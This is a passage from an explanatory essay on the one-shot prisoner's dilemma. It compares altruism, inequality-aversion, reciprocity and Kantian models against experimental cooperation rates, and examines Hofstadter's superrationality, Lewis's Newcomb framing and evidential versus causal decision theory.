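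(1 + w)(R + P − T − S)

A higher p therefore favours cooperating only if R + P is greater than T + S. In the standard example, R + P is 4 and T + S is 5, so a higher p favours defecting. This is a serious problem for the idea that simple altruism explains how real people play, because people who expect more cooperation generally cooperate much more themselves.

The thresholds also vary greatly with the payoffs. The next table applies the same two calculations to games that people have played for money. Gächter and colleagues measured the cooperation rates for the numbered games among MTurk workers who played only once.

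| Game (T, R, P, S) | Measured cooperation | Half-weight altruist cooperates if | Inequality-averse player cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues (7, 3, 2, 1) | 23% | p is below 33% | Never |
| Charness and colleagues (7, 6, 2, 1) | 60% | Always | p is above 64% |
| Gächter and colleagues, game 2 (600, 500, 200, 20) | 64% | Always | p is above 68% |
| Gächter and colleagues, game 4 (800, 500, 200, 20) | 53% | p is below 67% | p is above 79% |
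| Gächter and colleagues, game 8 (800, 500, 400, 40) | 53% | Never | p is above 84% |
| Gächter and colleagues, preliminary experiment (12, 10.80, 0.20, 0) | 77% | Always | p is above 55% |

An inequality-averse player who knew the true cooperation rate should defect in every game except the last. In that game, mutual defection pays almost nothing, so a cooperator has little money to lose, and 77% of the students cooperated.

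### How reciprocity creates two equilibria

If both players have weights of 0.6 and know this about each other, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to defecting drops from 3 to 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to −3. Neither option is dominant, and which is better depends on the expected cooperation rate. According to Fehr and Schmidt, mutual defection is the only equilibrium if just one player dislikes being ahead strongly enough to return cooperation. In the standard example, returning cooperation requires a β above 0.4.

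Other kinds of reciprocity have the same effect. Charness and colleagues describe a theory by the economist Matthew Rabin in which people want to be kind to those who are kind to them. In this theory, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both players care enough about kindness, and they have to care more when returning a kindness costs more money.

How high p has to be depends mainly on how much the player hates being exploited. Take someone who minds being ahead (β = 0.6) but doesn't mind being behind (α = 0). Defecting on a cooperator is still worth 2 to them instead of 5, but being exploited is worth 0 instead of −3. Cooperating is then better by 1 against a cooperator and worse by 1 against a defector, so the threshold falls from 80% to 50%. More generally, this person cooperates if

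p > 1/(5β − 1)

With β = 0.7 the threshold is 40%, and with β = 0.6 it is 50%. A careful forecast matters most for people with β between those values, because the plausible range for strangers' cooperation is also 40% to 50%.

Expectations of this kind can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 70% of a group will cooperate if they expect at least half the group to, and the rest are selfish. If everyone expects 60% to cooperate, 70% will, and people who learn the result will have no reason to change. If everyone expects 40%, nobody will cooperate, and again the result will give them no reason to change. But if only 40% of the group are willing to return cooperation, an expectation of 60% can't last, because at most 40% will cooperate, and they will stop once they see this.

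By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, the standard example is in this last position. Based on offers in ultimatum games, they suppose that 40% of people have β = 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or zero. They suppose that α is 1 for 30% of people, 4 for 10%, and 0.5 or zero for the rest. Only people with β = 0.6 might return cooperation, and since α can't be smaller than β, they must be the 40% with α of 1 or 4. Their thresholds in the standard example are 86% and 95%. At most 40% of people would ever cooperate, so players with accurate expectations would all defect.

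This is clearly wrong for people who play once. But Fehr and Schmidt mainly wanted to explain how people behave after several rounds, and they acknowledge that their model can't explain how play changes over time. In the final round of the public goods games they collected, 73% of 1,042 people gave nothing. One-shot players may cooperate more because they are too optimistic, or because they mind being exploited less than the model assumes.

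### Which preferences fit what people do

The guesses in the $5 version of the Charness game suggest that people don't mind being exploited all that much. With both weights at 0.6, the threshold in that game is 74%, but the students who cooperated expected a rate of only 65% on average. With α at zero, the threshold is 38%, which lies between the cooperators' average guess and the defectors' 30%. (This is only suggestive, since cooperators may have raised their guesses to match their choices.)

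In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners’ dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compared six models. They had 96 students in Zurich play a sequential game with T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5. Each student chose a move as first mover and a response to each possible first move as second mover. The students also estimated how often others would cooperate as second mover, and earned money for accuracy.

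An altruist who moves second in this game should cooperate with a cooperator only if w is at least 0.8, but with a defector if w is at least 0.125. So no altruist of this kind would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, as 38% of the students did.

The researchers sorted the students into eight groups by their choices, gave each group the weights that suited it best, and counted how many students' choices each model could explain:

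| Model | What the player values | Students explained | Score with a penalty for flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Own money | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | Own money and, at a fixed weight, the partner's | 44% | 0.02 |
| Inequality aversion | Own money and equality | 60% | 0.28 |
| Conditional welfare | The partner's money, with a weight that depends on who is ahead | 82% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | As above, but with less concern for a partner who defected | 83% | 0.26 |
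| Partial Kantian morality | Own money, and what one would earn if the partner acted the same way | 83% | 0.33 |

Because a vague model can fit almost anything, the last column subtracts the share of possible expectations that would have counted as a success. It comes from a stricter version of the test with only four groups. Altruism does barely better than chance, and the Kantian model comes out ahead. But when Miettinen and colleagues used conditional logit, a standard statistical method, the conditional welfare and reciprocity models did best with the four groups. When they fitted one set of weights to all the students, the best weights for altruism and Kantian morality were both zero, mainly because about 85% of second movers defected after a defection. The test therefore gives good reason to reject pure selfishness and simple altruism, but it doesn't show which of the other models is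 right.

It also supports the idea that people mind being exploited less than Fehr and Schmidt assumed. When the researchers dropped the requirement that α be at least as large as β, inequality aversion explained 79% of the students instead of 60%.

People may have different motives in a sequential game than in a simultaneous one, where they have no known act to repay. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play both kinds. Starting from the Charness game, they compared a version in which mutual cooperation paid each player $4 with one in which it paid one player $4 and the other $6. Players who want to maximize the pair's total earnings should prefer the second version. Yet in simultaneous play, the players who would get $4 from mutual cooperation in both versions cooperated significantly more when their partner would also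 get $4. Schneider and Shields conclude that equality matters more than the total.

The players who stood to get $6 cooperated about as often as when they stood to get $4 (36% against 35%), even though cooperating cost them less at $6. They may have disliked being ahead, or expected less cooperation from a partner who would get the smaller share. Equal payoffs might also encourage cooperation by making mutual cooperation the obvious outcome to aim for.

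Players probably have a mixture of motives. Van Leeuwen and Alger, in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated the preferences of individual players in several social dilemmas and found two or three types. Every type had some Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both.

None of these models reliably predicts what a particular person will do. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports an experiment in which the same people played four games, including a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Measurements of each person's aversion to inequality predicted the group's behaviour reasonably well, but individuals' behaviour less well. Someone who rejects unfair offers in one game may still defect on a cooperator in another.

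### Whether it is still a prisoner's dilemma

Some game theorists would object that most of these choosers aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma. In game theory, payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, including guilt and generosity. A player who prefers to cooperate has payoffs that don't fit the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation can't show that cooperating is ever rational in one.

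*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) examines a stronger version of this argument from the economist Ken Binmore. In Binmore's view, payoffs only record choices. If Adam would defect after learning that Eve had cooperated, and also after learning that she had defected, we write a higher payoff for defecting in both cases. If Adam is consistent, he will also defect when he doesn't know what Eve has chosen.

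Lehtinen agrees that people should defect in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that anyone who cooperates must have had motives or constraints missing from the description. But he denies that the choices in a game can define its payoffs, because a player in a simultaneous game never chooses between two certain outcomes. Asking what a player would do if they knew the other's choice means asking about a different game.

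In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, players sometimes cooperated when they didn't know their partner's choice. In about two thirds of those cases, the same players defected both when they knew their partner had cooperated and when they knew their partner had defected. By Binmore's test, they were therefore in a true prisoner's dilemma, yet they cooperated. Binmore could answer that they were inconsistent, and that is probably right, but it means that whether the payoffs form a true prisoner's dilemma doesn't fully determine what people do.

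The best reply to the general objection is that experimenters control the rules and the money but not what players want. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls the rules and material payoffs a game protocol, as distinct from the game, which also includes the players' preferences. A 50% cooperation rate therefore refutes only the combination of two claims, that people choose dominant options and that they want only money.

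Weibull adds that even the final amounts may not capture what a player cares about. A person might refuse money because it was stolen, and people's willingness to reject a stingy offer seems to depend on what else the other side could have offered. A preference for repaying trust also depends on how the players reached an outcome, as well as on what each gets.

Someone deciding what to do should take the objection into account by replacing the dollars with what each outcome is worth to them, then checking whether either option is dominant. They don't have to do the same for their partner, because the only thing they need to know about their partner is p.

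### Moral reasons to cooperate

Many people think they should cooperate even if they would rather have the money. Some arguments for this hold no matter how few people cooperate, while others are no longer convincing if the partner will probably defect.

The simplest argument for cooperating is that it does more good than harm. In the standard example, the chooser loses 1 + p and the partner gains 4 − p, so together they gain 3 − 2p, which is always positive. But this depends on the payoffs. In the Charness game with R = $3, two cooperators earn $6 in total, while a cooperator and a defector earn $8, so an impartial person should cooperate only if p is below 2/3. The argument also fails for someone who would be just as happy for the organiser to keep the money, like some players in Scott Alexander's raffle.

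According to a Kantian argument, people should make the choice they could want everybody to make. Mutual cooperation pays $3 each and mutual defection $1, so they should cooperate, whatever other people actually do. This moral test doesn't require believing that the partner will choose the same way.

The argument does depend on p for someone who gives it only partial weight. In the model that Miettinen and colleagues tested, a player gives weight κ to what they would earn if both made the same choice, and 1 − κ to what they expect to earn. In the standard example, this player cooperates if

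2κ > (1 − κ)(1 + p)

A player with κ above one half always cooperates, and a player with κ below one third always defects. A player in between cooperates only if p is low enough, because a higher p makes defecting more profitable but doesn't change the strength of the moral argument. At p = 45%, players cooperate if their κ is above 0.42.

One objection is that it makes little sense to act as though everyone would cooperate when most people won't. This objection is weaker in this game than in many others, because a cooperator who meets a defector loses only $1 and gives the defector $4. It is much stronger in the red and blue button question, where anyone who presses blue dies if only a small minority presses it.

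Appeals to fairness usually depend on p. On a common view, people should do their part in an arrangement that benefits them if the others are doing theirs, and owe nothing to those who aren't. Defecting is then wrong only if the partner cooperates. If the chooser would pay m dollars to avoid wronging a cooperator, they should cooperate when p(m − 2) > 1 − p, or

m > 1 + 1/p

At p = 45%, m has to be more than $3.22, slightly more than the $3 that a cooperator loses when the other player defects. At p = 20% it has to be more than $6, and at p = 90% only more than $2.11. So a fair-minded person can reasonably cooperate with a partner who has just promised to, and defect against experienced players who have stopped cooperating.

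On a stricter view of fairness, the players could owe each other the same good faith however likely each is to cooperate, because they choose at the same time and neither can see the other's choice. The two views disagree about whether the duty comes from the partner's actual cooperation or from the players' equal position, and knowing the cooperation rate can't settle that. A promise to cooperate also gives a reason that doesn't depend on p, unless the promise was conditional on the partner keeping theirs.

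Suppose a person cares only about how much the worse-off player gets. Cooperating gives the worse-off player $3 if the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, while defecting gives the worse-off player $1 if the partner also defects and nothing otherwise. This person should therefore cooperate if 3p > 1 − p, which means p must be above 25%. Strangers playing for the first time cooperate at a rate well above that, but a reasonable forecast for players who have already met twenty different partners is 20% to 30%, so either choice could be better with them.

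## The best choice when one's own decision is evidence about the other's

A player who cares only about money should defect if the partner's choice has nothing to do with their own. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that rational players can't assume their choices are unrelated, because people who reason well about the same problem will reach the same answer. He published this argument and a small test of it in *Scientific American* in 1983, and reprinted both in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985).

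### Hofstadter's argument and his test

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to make a single choice, which would count in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were those of the standard example ($5, $3, $1 and $0), and the magazine paid them. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. A lone defector would get $95, and the others would get $54 each. He told his friends to make as much money for themselves as possible and not to consult anyone.

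Hofstadter compares the choice to dividing 507 by 13. Two children at opposite ends of the country will both write 39, though neither influences the other, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. If reason alone determines what to do in the dilemma, the answer is the same for everybody, so either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so a rational player should cooperate.

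Suppose the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes, so defecting seems to earn more whatever they contain. Hofstadter replies that whatever reasoning makes a player defect now will have made the others defect earlier. Similarly, a child who notices a mistake and corrects an answer from 49 to 39 doesn't think this changes the answers in the other envelopes, and only revises their belief about them.

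He calls players superrational if they reason this way, expect the others to do so, expect the others to expect it, and so on. Such players could also decide by flipping a weighted coin. If both cooperate with probability x in the two-player game, each expects to earn 1 + 3x − x² dollars. This amount increases with x, reaching $3 at x = 1, so they do best by cooperating for certain.

Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate. Instead, fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15.

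The friends' reasons are more informative than the totals. Hofstadter quotes nobody who cooperated because they expected the others to reason as they did. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan tossed a coin, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather buy the Brooklyn Bridge than sell it, and Charles Brenner didn't want a magazine to print his name as a defector. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner defected with a sigh, and Robert Axelrod, whose work shows the advantages of cooperating in repeated games, did so without hesitation. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and defected because his choice couldn't affect anybody else's.

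This doesn't refute the argument, which is about players who are all rational and know this about each other. It does show that intelligent people can't count on being such a group, even when the organiser has picked them for their intelligence. If the argument had convinced just one of the defectors, that person would have received $18 instead of $43. (As a measure of how often people cooperate, six out of twenty is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.)

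Unlike Hofstadter's friends, the readers of his column had read his argument before they chose. At the end of the column he announced a lottery with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. He later estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If they had all been superrational, each would have thrown an imaginary die with about 6,667 sides and entered only if one particular side came up. On average, he would then have received one or two entries and paid out about $520,000.

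More than 2,000 postcards arrived. Of these, 1,133 asked for a single entry, which alone would have cut the prize to under $900. But 33 people asked for a million entries and 14 asked for a googolplex, a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the universe, so the prize was practically zero. The lottery is a poor measure of how many readers the argument persuaded, because people who threw the die and lost had no reason to write. It does show that a scheme that depends on everyone's restraint fails if a few people ignore it.

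### The dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Even if perfect reasoners all reach the same answer, that answer need not be to cooperate. The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* restates Hofstadter's argument that if both players know they reason alike, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so they should choose the better of those two outcomes. A causal decision theorist can agree that only these outcomes are possible and still think that correct reasoning leads both players to defect. The children all write 39, but not because it would be the best number for everyone to write. Hofstadter's argument also needs the premise that a player should judge each option by supposing that correct reasoning leads to it. Evidential theorists accept something close to this premise, and causal theorists reject it.

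The philosopher David Lewis had already made the disagreement precise in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He imagines two prisoners who can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each also gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000. The payoffs are T = $1,001,000, R = $1,000,000, P = $1,000 and S = $0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars and may also get a million, but nothing they do can affect whether they get the million. Newcomb's problem, with its closed box and guaranteed sum, has the same structure, except that the million depends on a prediction of the player's choice. Lewis argues that this difference doesn't matter. Nobody has to make the prediction in advance, or even think of it as a prediction, as long as some process the player can't influence has an outcome that tends to match the player's choice. One such process would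 be to put a replica of the player in the same position and see what it does. The other prisoner is such a replica, though usually not a good one.

Lewis averages two probabilities, that the other prisoner matches the player's choice if the player takes the thousand and that they match it if the player leaves the thousand. By evidential reasoning, the player should leave the thousand (cooperate) if this average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the thousand divided by the million. This threshold is 50.05%, so the other prisoner has to match the player only slightly more often than a coin flip would.

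Lewis would take the thousand, however alike the prisoners are and however sure they are of deciding alike. He reasons that taking it makes him a thousand dollars better off whatever the other prisoner does. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he says that people who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem think they are choosing between a million and a thousand. In his view nobody ever has that choice, because the million is either already there or not.

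Leslie (1991) finds Lewis's examples more convincing than Lewis does. He imagines a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double does the same, so he can make certain that a bird dies there by killing one here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and says that it is as good as real causation for getting things done. His view is hard to dismiss when the other player is an exact double, because a player can then be certain of getting $3 by cooperating and $1 by defecting. But a stranger isn't a double, so in practice the best choice depends a great deal on how alike the two players are.

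### How alike the players have to be

Suppose the partner reaches the same choice as the player, by the same reasoning, with probability m. Otherwise the partner reasons in some unrelated way and cooperates at rate c. In the standard example, the player's expected earnings are then:

- from cooperating, 3m + (1 − m) × 3c
- from defecting, m + (1 − m)(1 + 4c)

Cooperating earns more on average if

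3m − (1 − m)c > 1

which is the same as m > (1 + c)/(3 + c). At c = 45%, m has to be above 42%.

| Cooperation among partners who reason differently | Smallest m that justifies cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 45% | 42% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

The bar rises with c because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector.

Payoffs matter more than c does. If half of the people who reason differently cooperate, the condition in any prisoner's dilemma becomes

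m > (1 − K)/(1 + K)

where K is the K-index. For the standard example, with K = 0.4, this gives 43%. For the Charness game with R = $6 it gives 20%, and for game 8 in the Gächter experiments, where mutual cooperation pays only a little more than mutual defection, it gives 77%.

It is easy to overestimate m, because it counts only partners who would have chosen differently if the player's reasoning had come out differently. Two people who decide by tossing coins make the same choice half the time, but m is zero for them. A partner who cooperates out of kindness would have done so whatever the player decided, and so counts towards c.

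The value of m equals the gap between p(C|C) and p(C|D), the partner's chances of cooperating if one cooperates and if one defects. That gap was nine percentage points among the strangers in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues and 11 points among the finalists on *Golden Balls*. No gap measured between real players is close to 42 points.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. In a comment on the forum post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (gwern, 2012), orthonormal describes the choice as one made only on behalf of people who are reasoning in the same reflective way. The commenter would have cooperated with copies of themselves but defected in Hofstadter's game, since none of his friends seemed to think like this. If 30% of the friends who reasoned differently cooperated, a player would have needed at least eight like-minded people among the other nineteen to earn more by cooperating.

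In the standard example, a player can have reason to cooperate even if they think the partner probably reasons differently. Other games leave far less room for doubt, such as one invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who pushes theirs gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. A person should push if they think each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pushing. Hofstadter describes how doubt can grow in this game, because someone who notices their own slight hesitation will realise that the others are probably hesitating too.

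### One's own choice as a sample of one

A player's choice can also be evidence about a partner who doesn't reason as they do. A player who doesn't know how common cooperation is can learn a little about it from their own behaviour, because they belong to the same population.

Psychologists first treated this as a mistake. In 1977 Lee Ross and two colleagues named it the false consensus effect, since people who make opposite choices and each expect others to agree with them can't all be right. Robyn Dawes defended the inference in 1989. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his argument with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of coloured chips. A woman who draws a blue chip should give a higher estimate of the share of blue chips than her fiancé, who has drawn nothing. In the same way, if she enjoys Bergman films and he doesn't, they can reasonably disagree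 about how popular the films are. Dawes (1999) explains that a common trait is more likely to turn up in any one member of a population, so finding it in one member, even oneself, makes it more likely to be common. He also argued that anyone who ignores a sample of one would have to ignore samples of any size, since a large sample is made up of single observations.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution, which also shows how much one observation should count. Its two parameters, a and b, work roughly like the numbers of cooperators and defectors someone has seen so far, and the forecast probability that the next person cooperates is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) represents complete ignorance, in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each cooperator observed adds one to a, and each defector adds one to b.

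If a player counts their own choice as one more observation, the forecast for the partner becomes

- (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) if the player cooperates
- a/(a + b + 1) if the player defects

The forecast that the other person will cooperate is higher after cooperating than after defecting by 1/(a + b + 1). For someone with no data (a = b = 1), the forecast is two thirds after cooperating and one third after defecting, a difference of 33 points. For someone who has seen 100 other people choose, a + b is 102 and the difference is 1/103, or about 1 point.

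This gap replaces the earlier m, and a/(a + b) replaces c. Even with no data, a selfish evidential reasoner in the standard example should defect, because they expect $2.33 from defecting and $2 from cooperating.

The evidence can matter more in other games. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5, whatever the partner does (T = 5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −1). If cooperating raises the chance that the partner cooperates by g, it yields 5g − 1 more than defecting on average.

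| Other people's choices already observed | Gap | Average gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | +0.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 17% | −0.17 |
| 10 | 8% | −0.62 |
| 100 | 1% | −0.95 |

A selfish player who treats their own choice as evidence about the other player's should cooperate if they know nothing about how people behave, but defect after seeing three other people's choices, whatever those were. Each observation makes the player surer of the cooperation rate, so their own choice becomes weaker evidence about what the other player will do.

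Someone who has read about these experiments has some idea of the cooperation rate in a new game, but doesn't know it exactly. For them, the gap equals the variance of the rate divided by c(1 − c). With a standard deviation of 16 points between experiments and an average near 50%, the gap is 0.16²/0.25, or about 10 points. That is too small to justify cooperating in the standard example or in the game where giving up 1 gives 5. In Lewis's game, where a thousand dollars is set against a million, it is a hundred times the gap needed. An evidential reasoner who started from ignorance would have to watch almost a thousand other people choose before taking the thousand dollars.

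A small gap can still matter to someone who also cares about the partner. In the standard example at c = 45%, they must value the partner's dollar at 41 cents or more for cooperating to be the better choice, and a gap of 10 points lowers that threshold to about 33 cents.

Caspar Oesterheld, another commenter on the gwern post, disagrees with orthonormal, who thought that a group of people familiar with these ideas offered a better reason to cooperate than Hofstadter's friends did. Oesterheld thinks such a group offers a weaker reason. Someone who comes up with the argument alone, with no idea what others do, learns a lot from their own decision, while someone who has read the studies and knows that forum members tend to cooperate learns very little. Orthonormal is right that familiarity with the argument makes a partner more likely to share one's reasoning, and Oesterheld is right that published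 results make one's own choice less informative about the general rate.

If the partner is an exact replica, data about strangers don't weaken the evidence that a player's own choice gives about the partner's. A player might know that 45% of the population cooperates and still be certain that the replica will make the same choice they do. Hofstadter's rational players are the extreme case of the Beta distribution in which a and b are both close to zero. They will all make the same choice, but nobody knows which until they observe one player's choice.

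### How people use their own choice

People seem to give their own choice more weight than the calculation allows. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, and later what percentage of adults would agree. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who disagreed. That difference alone could be reasonable, since a student's own answer is evidence about other people's. But the students also tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they agreed with, relative to the others, which careful use of the evidence wouldn't produce. Telling them about the bias didn't remove it, and neither did showing them the right answer after each estimate.

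In another of their experiments, people saw the answers of 20 randomly chosen others, who all agreed with each other, but their own answers still swayed their estimates too much. For someone who starts from ignorance and sees 20 other answers, their own answer should move the estimate by only 1/23, or about four percentage points.

Players in a prisoner's dilemma often act as if their own choice were their only evidence about what others will do. In the $5 version of the Charness game, cooperators guessed on average that 65% of players would cooperate, and defectors guessed 30%. These guesses are close to the two thirds and one third that someone who started in complete ignorance would guess after cooperating or defecting.

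The psychologist Joachim Krueger thinks that projection of this kind explains much of the cooperation in one-shot games. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) explain in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that players who expect others to choose as they do can foresee only mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and even a selfish player prefers the first. These players only need to accept that any one person is more likely to be in the majority than outside it, because the majority by definition includes most people. They don't need the magical belief that they can influence the partner.

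Even if a partner is more likely than not to make the same choice, cooperating isn't necessarily the better choice, because a cooperator will still sometimes meet a defector. Cooperators have to expect cooperation from their partners more often than defectors do, by enough to cover that loss. In the $5 Charness game the gap has to be above about 33 percentage points, and the students' guesses were 34 points apart. With those guesses, cooperators could expect $3.58 and defectors $3.52, so selfish students who projected their own choice onto their partners would have been almost indifferent, and about half the students cooperated.

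The other versions of that game are harder for the theory to explain. With R = $3, the necessary gap is about 71 points if half of the others cooperate, yet 23% of students cooperated. With R = $6, the gap is only 20 points, yet 40% defected. Projection can explain why cooperation rises with R, as the abstract of *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* points out. To explain the size of the rise, though, projection would have to vary enormously from person to person, or other motives would have to contribute.

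There is some direct evidence that projection matters. *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that players who project their attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate. Acevedo and Krueger (2005), in *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people reason this way about human partners but not about non-human ones, as we would expect if they are using themselves as a sample of human beings.

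Krueger and colleagues tested whether cooperators expect cooperation only because it makes their own choice look sensible. They used the volunteer's dilemma, in which one of two people has to bear a cost so that both can benefit, and each would like to do the opposite of what the other does. Across studies with more than 1,000 participants, people still tended to expect the other person to choose as they did. Expecting the other person to volunteer is a reason not to volunteer, so this is good evidence that people project their own choices onto others even when doing so doesn't justify those choices.

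People expect others to be like them, but that doesn't show that they choose on that basis. *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings* (Berger, 2018) tested this with 434 students in Vienna. Each student chose between a low prize and a high prize, and one student drawn at random from those who picked the less popular prize received it. In some classes the prizes were €50 and €60, and in others €20 and €100.

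Students who expected everyone else to think exactly as they did would have to choose partly at random, since nobody wins a prize that everyone chooses. They would choose the low prize about three times in four, so that the high prize would probably be the less popular one. In fact, 41% chose the low prize when the prizes were €50 and €60, and 25% did when they were €20 and €100. Both shares were even further from three in four than the 49% and 43% that standard game theory predicts.

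This is strong evidence against the formal theory that players choose whatever would be best if everybody chose it, but weaker evidence against projection in the prisoner's dilemma, where players compare two simple outcomes. Berger himself thinks the calculation in his game is too complicated to guide anyone's choice.

### The causal reply and the known inclination

According to Berger, evidential reasoning is relatively uncontroversial after a player has chosen. A causal theorist can accept everything Dawes says about samples of one, including that someone who has just cooperated should raise their estimate of how many others will. But the causal theorist denies that this gives anyone a reason to cooperate.

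A person who draws a blue chip from an urn at random learns something about the urn's contents, but a person who looks inside and picks a blue chip on purpose learns almost nothing from its color, however much they wanted the urn to be full of blue chips. A player who cooperates in order to have good news about the partner is doing something similar to picking the chip on purpose.

An evidential theorist can answer that the partner may be choosing deliberately too. If so, the player's decision to cooperate for evidential reasons is a sign that other evidential reasoners will do the same. This is a good answer, but the decision is still little evidence about people who cooperate out of kindness or defect because defecting is dominant, so the relevant m is at most the share of people who decide evidentially. None of the friends Hofstadter quotes decided that way.

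Another reply is that players often know which way they are leaning before they choose. Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical and concluded that about a third of the group would cooperate. Then he worked out that defecting would earn him far more, and defected. He had already used his inclination as evidence about the others, so his forecast was one third whether he cooperated or defected, and defecting is always better when the two forecasts are equal.

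Hofstadter objects that Buresh stopped too soon. If Buresh is typical, the other players will also notice their leanings, do the same calculation and defect. Hofstadter has a point, since knowing one's inclination removes only the evidence that comes from the inclination. An exact replica also shares each further step of reasoning, so until the player decides, they don't know what the replica will do.

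For strangers, Buresh's approach seems about right. Two people may well have similar first impulses, since they share a culture and have read the same instructions, but they are much less likely to go through the same series of second thoughts. A person who knows which way they lean should therefore use that to adjust their forecast of the partner's choice, and then treat the partner's choice as independent of whatever they do next. A person who can't tell which way they lean will learn something from their own choice, but one observation rarely justifies moving the forecast by more than about 10 points.

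### A chooser who is unsure which theory is right

Philosophers haven't settled whether evidential or causal decision theory is correct, so a chooser may reasonably be unsure. One option is to weight each theory's verdict by how likely the chooser thinks the theory is to be right.

Suppose a selfish player gives probability q to evidential theory and 1 − q to causal theory. In the standard example, evidential theory puts the advantage of cooperating at m(3 + c) − (1 + c). Causal theory puts it at −(1 + c), if the player expects the partner to cooperate with probability c. The weighted average is positive when

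q × m > (1 + c)/(3 + c)

The right-hand side is the same as before, so doubt about evidential theory has the same effect as doubt about whether the partner reasons the same way. At c = 45%, the product has to be above 42%.

| Partner | m | Confidence in evidential theory needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replica | 100% | 42% |
| Very similar reasoner | 80% | 53% |
| Somewhat similar reasoner | 50% | 84% |
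| Stranger in a new experiment | 10% | Not even certainty is enough |

In Lewis's game, the product only has to exceed 0.1%. For someone who is 95% sure that Lewis is right, and whose partner is a stranger with m = 10%, it is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so they should leave the thousand. On this calculation, leaving it is worth 0.005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $4,000 more than taking it.

Many people will find it odd to follow a theory they think is almost certainly wrong because more money is at stake under it. The calculation also assumes that a dollar of expected gain means the same thing in both theories, although they define expected gain differently. A causal theorist could say that leaving the thousand isn't a gamble with a small chance of winning a million, because it can't cause the million to be there.

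The obvious alternative is to follow whichever theory one thinks more likely. This avoids the odd result in Lewis's game, but it ignores the stakes. A player 51% confident in evidential theory would give up the thousand even if the benefit were one dollar under that theory and the loss were the full thousand under causal theory. Weighing the stakes seems the better rule when they are of similar size under both theories, as in the standard example. It is much less convincing when the stakes are hundreds of times larger under one theory than under the other.

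The choice between these rules makes no difference to a selfish player who meets a stranger in the standard example, because both theories recommend defecting. It makes a small difference to a player who also cares about the partner. If that player is equally confident in the two theories and m = 10%, weighing them lowers the value the player must put on the partner's dollar to justify cooperating from 41 cents to about 37.
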